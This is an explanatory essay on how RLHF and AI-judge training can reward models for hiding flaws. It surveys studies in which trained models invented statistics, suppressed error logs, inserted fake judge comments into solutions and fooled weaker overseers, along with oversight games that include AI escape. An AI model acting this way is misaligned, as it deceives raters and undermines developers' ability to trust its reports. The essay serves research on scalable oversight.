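Suppose a rater approves every correct answer, 10% of answers with an obvious flaw and 50% of answers with a hidden flaw. A model solves a task with probability $s$ and otherwise gives a flawed answer. Hiding the flaws raises its approval rate from $s + 0.1(1-s)$ to $s + 0.5(1-s)$, a gain of $0.4(1-s)$.

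| Chance of solving the task ($s$) | Approval with plain flaws | Approval with hidden flaws | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.28 |

The gain is small on tasks that the model nearly always solves and large on tasks at the edge of its ability or beyond, where raters are also often least sure of themselves. The model doesn't need to intend any deception, because the wrong answers that training reinforces are mostly those whose flaws the rater missed.

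Hiding flaws also weakens the incentive to improve. Raising $s$ by 10 percentage points adds 9 points of approval when flaws are easy to see but only 5 when they are hidden. A developer who sees only the approval rate can easily confuse hiding more flaws with solving more tasks. If approval at $s = 0.3$ rises from 37% to 65% because the model now hides its flaws, a developer who still assumes that raters catch nine flaws in ten would conclude that the model solves 61% of the tasks.

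### Approval and correctness in a human study

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in paid raters, using two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the model reads a long passage, chooses between two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Thirty-five raters had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Raters earned more for correct judgments.

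The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each task. For QuALITY, they tried two reward models: a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For APPS, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. Raters then judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

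| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| APPS, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 points for the general reward model. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance after training.

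The raters took at least as much care with programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the wrong programs had become harder to read, and some passed every test a rater wrote while failing most of the benchmark's tests. On QuALITY, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more plausible. One rater accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

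Wen and colleagues also trained the models on the true reward, which was given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test, and had raters judge 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and false approvals increased much less than under the flawed rewards. On QuALITY, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing because it had not been rewarded for convincing anyone, and raters often marked themselves unsure. In this experiment, most of the increase in misleading answers came from the error in the reward.

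### A flaw in the study

A later check casts doubt on how much the study shows about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the QuALITY reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was. The code also cut the passages so short during training that, by GPT-4o's judgment, 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The study's first author told them that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids and that the original paper doesn't mention the restriction.

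They retrained the model with the general reward model, gave both models the full story, and switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept Llama 3.1, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn the task, but something else in the original setup must have contributed to the hacking. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the models in the other two settings. In APPS, the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

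The two studies' main findings fit the worked example better than they fit each other. When the model can't find the answer, it can raise its reward only by sounding more convincing, and Wen and colleagues measured how well that works on people. When the model can find the answer, honest work may earn more reward, even with the same kind of reward model. Chandna and colleagues could also repair the reward because the missing information existed and they only had to supply it.

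### Raters who see only part of the work

Some information is missing because the rater never sees everything the model did. An assistant that installs software or searches the web may take hundreds of steps and show the user a short summary. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who know what they want and reason sensibly but see only part of what happened. Such a rater has to guess at the rest. RLHF then optimizes

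$$G_{\text{obs}} = \text{the value the rater expects, given what the rater saw}$$

instead of the true value $G$.

In their example, an agent installs graphics software and can suppress error messages, so a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. A rater who sees an empty log can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. To use invented numbers, suppose a successful installation is worth 5, no attempt 0, a visible failure −2, and a hidden failure −4 because the user will discover it later. Suppose also that attempts succeed half the time and that the rater thinks an empty log has a 25% chance of being a hidden failure. The rater then values an empty log at −1 on average.

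| What the agent does | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and leaves errors visible | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tries, and suppresses errors | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1.0 |

Training on these ratings teaches the agent to suppress errors, even though the rater would not want it to. The incentive disappears only if the rater attributes more than half of all silent logs to hidden failures. Lang and colleagues call this behavior *deceptive inflation*, in which the policy looks better than the optimal policy because the rater overestimates its performance more.

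A distrustful rater can also teach an agent bad habits. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, the rater will underestimate an agent that did its job quietly. The agent then learns to print long logs that the user doesn't want, to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, in which the policy corrects the rater's underestimate at the expense of true value. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, any policy that is best by the ratings but not in truth must show one or both failures, compared with a truly best policy that the ratings don't favor.

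Knowing exactly what the rater assumes about the things they can't see doesn't always help. In the installation example, the log of a success looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The rater's choices reveal only an average value over both possibilities, so a learned reward could assign any value to suppression, as long as the value of the other possibility kept the average the same. More comparisons would not narrow this down. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents with a reward model that took the rater's beliefs into account, the agents learned the best policy in three of four test cases. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors.

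Lang and colleagues' model overstates raters' ability in some respects, since real people don't reason this consistently, but it also understates their ability by assuming they never learn how the agent usually behaves. They note that a rater who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would rate it correctly without seeing the log. Real raters are somewhere in between, and may become more suspicious of silent logs after learning that a few came from runs that failed.

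### Predicting the rater or reporting the truth

The influential paper *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) argues that correcting the errors people find would still favor a model that predicts its raters over one that tells the truth. Its example is a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after a series of actions. Planning software then chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good, and these may include tampering with the cameras. The prediction model may contain the information that a camera no longer shows the real room. To extract this information, developers could train a *reporter*, an added part that answers questions such as whether a diamond is still in its vault.

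An honest reporter would translate what the prediction model has computed. Another reporter could instead predict what a person watching the footage would say. Both give the right answer wherever people judged the footage correctly. Where misleading footage led people to write wrong training labels, only the second reporter's answers match the labels.

Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and the developers correct two thirds of those errors. The table shows how often each rule would match the labels.

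| Rule the reporter learns | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Report the truth | 97% | 99% |
| Predict the original raters | 100% | 98% |
| Predict the labels, corrections included | 100% | 100% |

Correcting more than half of the errors makes honesty score higher than predicting the original raters. But honesty never scores higher than predicting the corrected labels, because those predictions also match every error that remains. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, even perfect labels would not make training favor either the truth or what the questioner believes, which is the same kind of tie as in CoinRun.

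Something other than the reward would then have to favor the honest reporter over one that imitates a person. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, ran a contest for ways to do this. One idea was to reward answers that depend on the prediction model's internal state, because a reporter that only imitates a person would ignore most of it. The center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories consistent with the footage. Its answers then vary with the state but are no more honest. If imitating a person is much simpler and faster than translating honestly, this trick is also simpler and faster than translating honestly. The counterexample shows that the method can fail, but not that it usually would.

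Cotra applied similar reasoning to a whole training program in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). In her scenario, developers use human feedback to train one powerful model on many kinds of tasks. She argues that raters don't always reward honesty, so a model that understands its situation will score higher by doing what they reward than by being honest. Penalizing deception that people catch may mostly teach the model to avoid being caught.

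### Whether honesty is easier to learn

These arguments identify the rule that scores highest, but training doesn't always find that rule. To predict the labels perfectly, a model must learn which mistakes raters make and which of those the developers notice. If the mistakes are rare and irregular, telling the truth may be much easier to learn and earn almost as much reward.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind provide some evidence from reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model acts as the rater. They trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. In one experiment, the prompt told the model to give a wrong final answer. It did so at first, sometimes clumsily, as when it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give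 a wrong answer". During training it came to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and its accuracy peaked near the level of a model without that instruction. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was the easier way to win the judge's approval.

But this didn't last when the model trained alone with a weakened judge. The model took about 20% of the training steps to learn to ignore the instruction, then increasingly learned to fool the judge. So honesty may come first because it is easier to learn, but that doesn't mean it will last once the easy gains are gone. Even a small remaining incentive to fool the judge could matter, as the few randomly placed coins did in CoinRun.

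Occasional thorough checks can change the incentive itself. In the worked example, suppose developers fully check a share $q$ of the answers, reject every flawed one they check, and subtract a penalty $P$ when the flaw was hidden. On a task the model has failed, hiding the flaw now gains

$$0.4\,(1-q) - qP$$

Hiding stops being worthwhile when developers check 29% of the answers if $P = 1$, or 9% if $P = 4$. Lang and colleagues likewise suggest mixing a few expensive, complete evaluations with many cheap, partial ones.

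This works only if the thorough check can find the truth, and for the hardest tasks, perhaps nobody can. The check also has to distinguish a hidden flaw from an honest mistake, or the model will be penalized for both and discouraged from attempting hard tasks. And if the model can recognize which kinds of task developers can check, it can learn to be honest on those and hide flaws on the rest. The reply is therefore strongest where checking takes a lot of work but is possible.

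### Helping the judge with a second model

When people can't check a model's work themselves, another model might point out the flaws. In *debate*, one model gives an answer, another argues against it, and a weaker judge decides. Ideally, a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, so the judge needs less skill than either debater.

Kenton and colleagues trained a single model as both solver and critic. The model wrote a solution and then a critique of it, which was limited to 100 words in most runs. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes that the answer was correct, and the critic's was the remaining share. The judge stayed fixed during training, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

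Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. It inserted comments that seemed to come from the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained these fake comments by 30% of the way through training. It also used an authoritative tone or declared the problem flawed. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

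With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. The peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the remaining gap. The sustained accuracy is more useful than the higher peak, because developers who lack the correct answers can't see when accuracy peaks and wouldn't know when to stop training.

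The critic could also mislead the judge. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to this by default unless developers restrict the players. The critic learned to argue against correct solutions even when its prompt told it to confirm them, because its reward depended on the solver losing. When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Giving the solver a second turn to answer the critique made the weakened judge more reliable, though the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

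A critic trained to tell the truth isn't an easy substitute. The model learned to classify solutions correctly when the researchers rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Knowing that an answer is wrong is evidently a different skill from convincing a weaker judge that it is. A fixed, untrained critic did no better than no critic.

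Other work from 2026 is less encouraging. Kenton and colleagues report that Elasky and colleagues found debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics and accuracy rose, but the critics exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results partly to their use of harder problems and more capable models.

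The competence gap between the judge and the model was also fairly small. The judge solved 66.7% of the problems by itself, only about 8 percentage points below the trained model's best score. Mathematics also has definite answers, and the researchers caution that a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one on questions that involve values or ambiguous evidence.

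In *weak-to-strong training*, developers train a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor that has no assistant, hoping the model learns the task the supervisor was attempting rather than the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2023 that strong models trained this way did better than their weak supervisors, though well short of strong models trained on correct labels. This is evidence against the claim that a model must learn to predict its rater. But the method probably works less well when the supervisor's mistakes are systematic, such as approving every answer that sounds confident.

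### Whether the gap is widening

If models improve and raters don't, undetected errors should become more common. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes with ability by having language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or expose an opponent. They measured general ability using Chatbot Arena's Elo scores. In Elo, a rating system from chess, a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. The researchers fitted lines to show how skill in each role rises with general ability.

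They used these lines to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent 400 points above it. They allowed oversight in a chain, where a trusted model vets a slightly stronger one, which then vets the next, and chose the number of steps that worked best.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after hearing both | 51.7% |
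| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberately planted fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge who guessed would succeed half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap in ability between judge and model grew. A chain works only if every step succeeds, so a chain of five independent steps that each work 90% of the time works only 59% of the time.

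The fitted lines are more encouraging than the totals. In Debate and Wargames, stronger overseers did better, but stronger opponents hardly did. In Mafia, both sides improved, but the overseers improved faster. Ability helped the opponent more only in Backdoor Code, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a planted fault that worked. Working faults written by stronger models were no more likely to escape notice. The results therefore don't support a general rule that deception improves faster than detection. They also can't be used to estimate a rate for human raters, because they come from models prompted to play a part, with other models as overseers.

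Evidence about people comes mostly from research on persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI systems and skilled humans persuaded other people in nearly 19,000 conversations. The skilled humans included 56 elite debaters who chose the topics, prepared for hours and could win cash bonuses. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 across the studies, shifted people's views on policy by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters. They also raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional fundraisers.

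Much of this advantage came from how much the AI systems wrote. In the first study, they averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. This resembles Kenton and colleagues' experience with long critiques, and suggests that limiting how much a model can say to a rater might help, although a short limit also leaves less room for a correct but complicated explanation.

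Persuading someone about a policy differs from getting a rater to approve a wrong answer. The study's participants weren't trying to catch errors, and it didn't measure whether their views became more accurate. The study also doesn't establish that persuasion grows with general capability. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of facts in a reply mattered more than the size of the model.

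Researchers have therefore measured a widening gap only within single training runs. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment without a critic, a fixed AI judge became steadily less reliable as the model trained against it. Wen and colleagues measured a similar decline in human raters' reliability after one round of RLHF, but in a setup that often put the correct answer out of reach. These studies did not measure whether the gap widens for human raters across successive generations of models, so that claim still rests on argument. To test it, researchers would need to give comparable raters the same tasks, with known answers and fixed time limits, and record how many wrong answers they approve from each new model.
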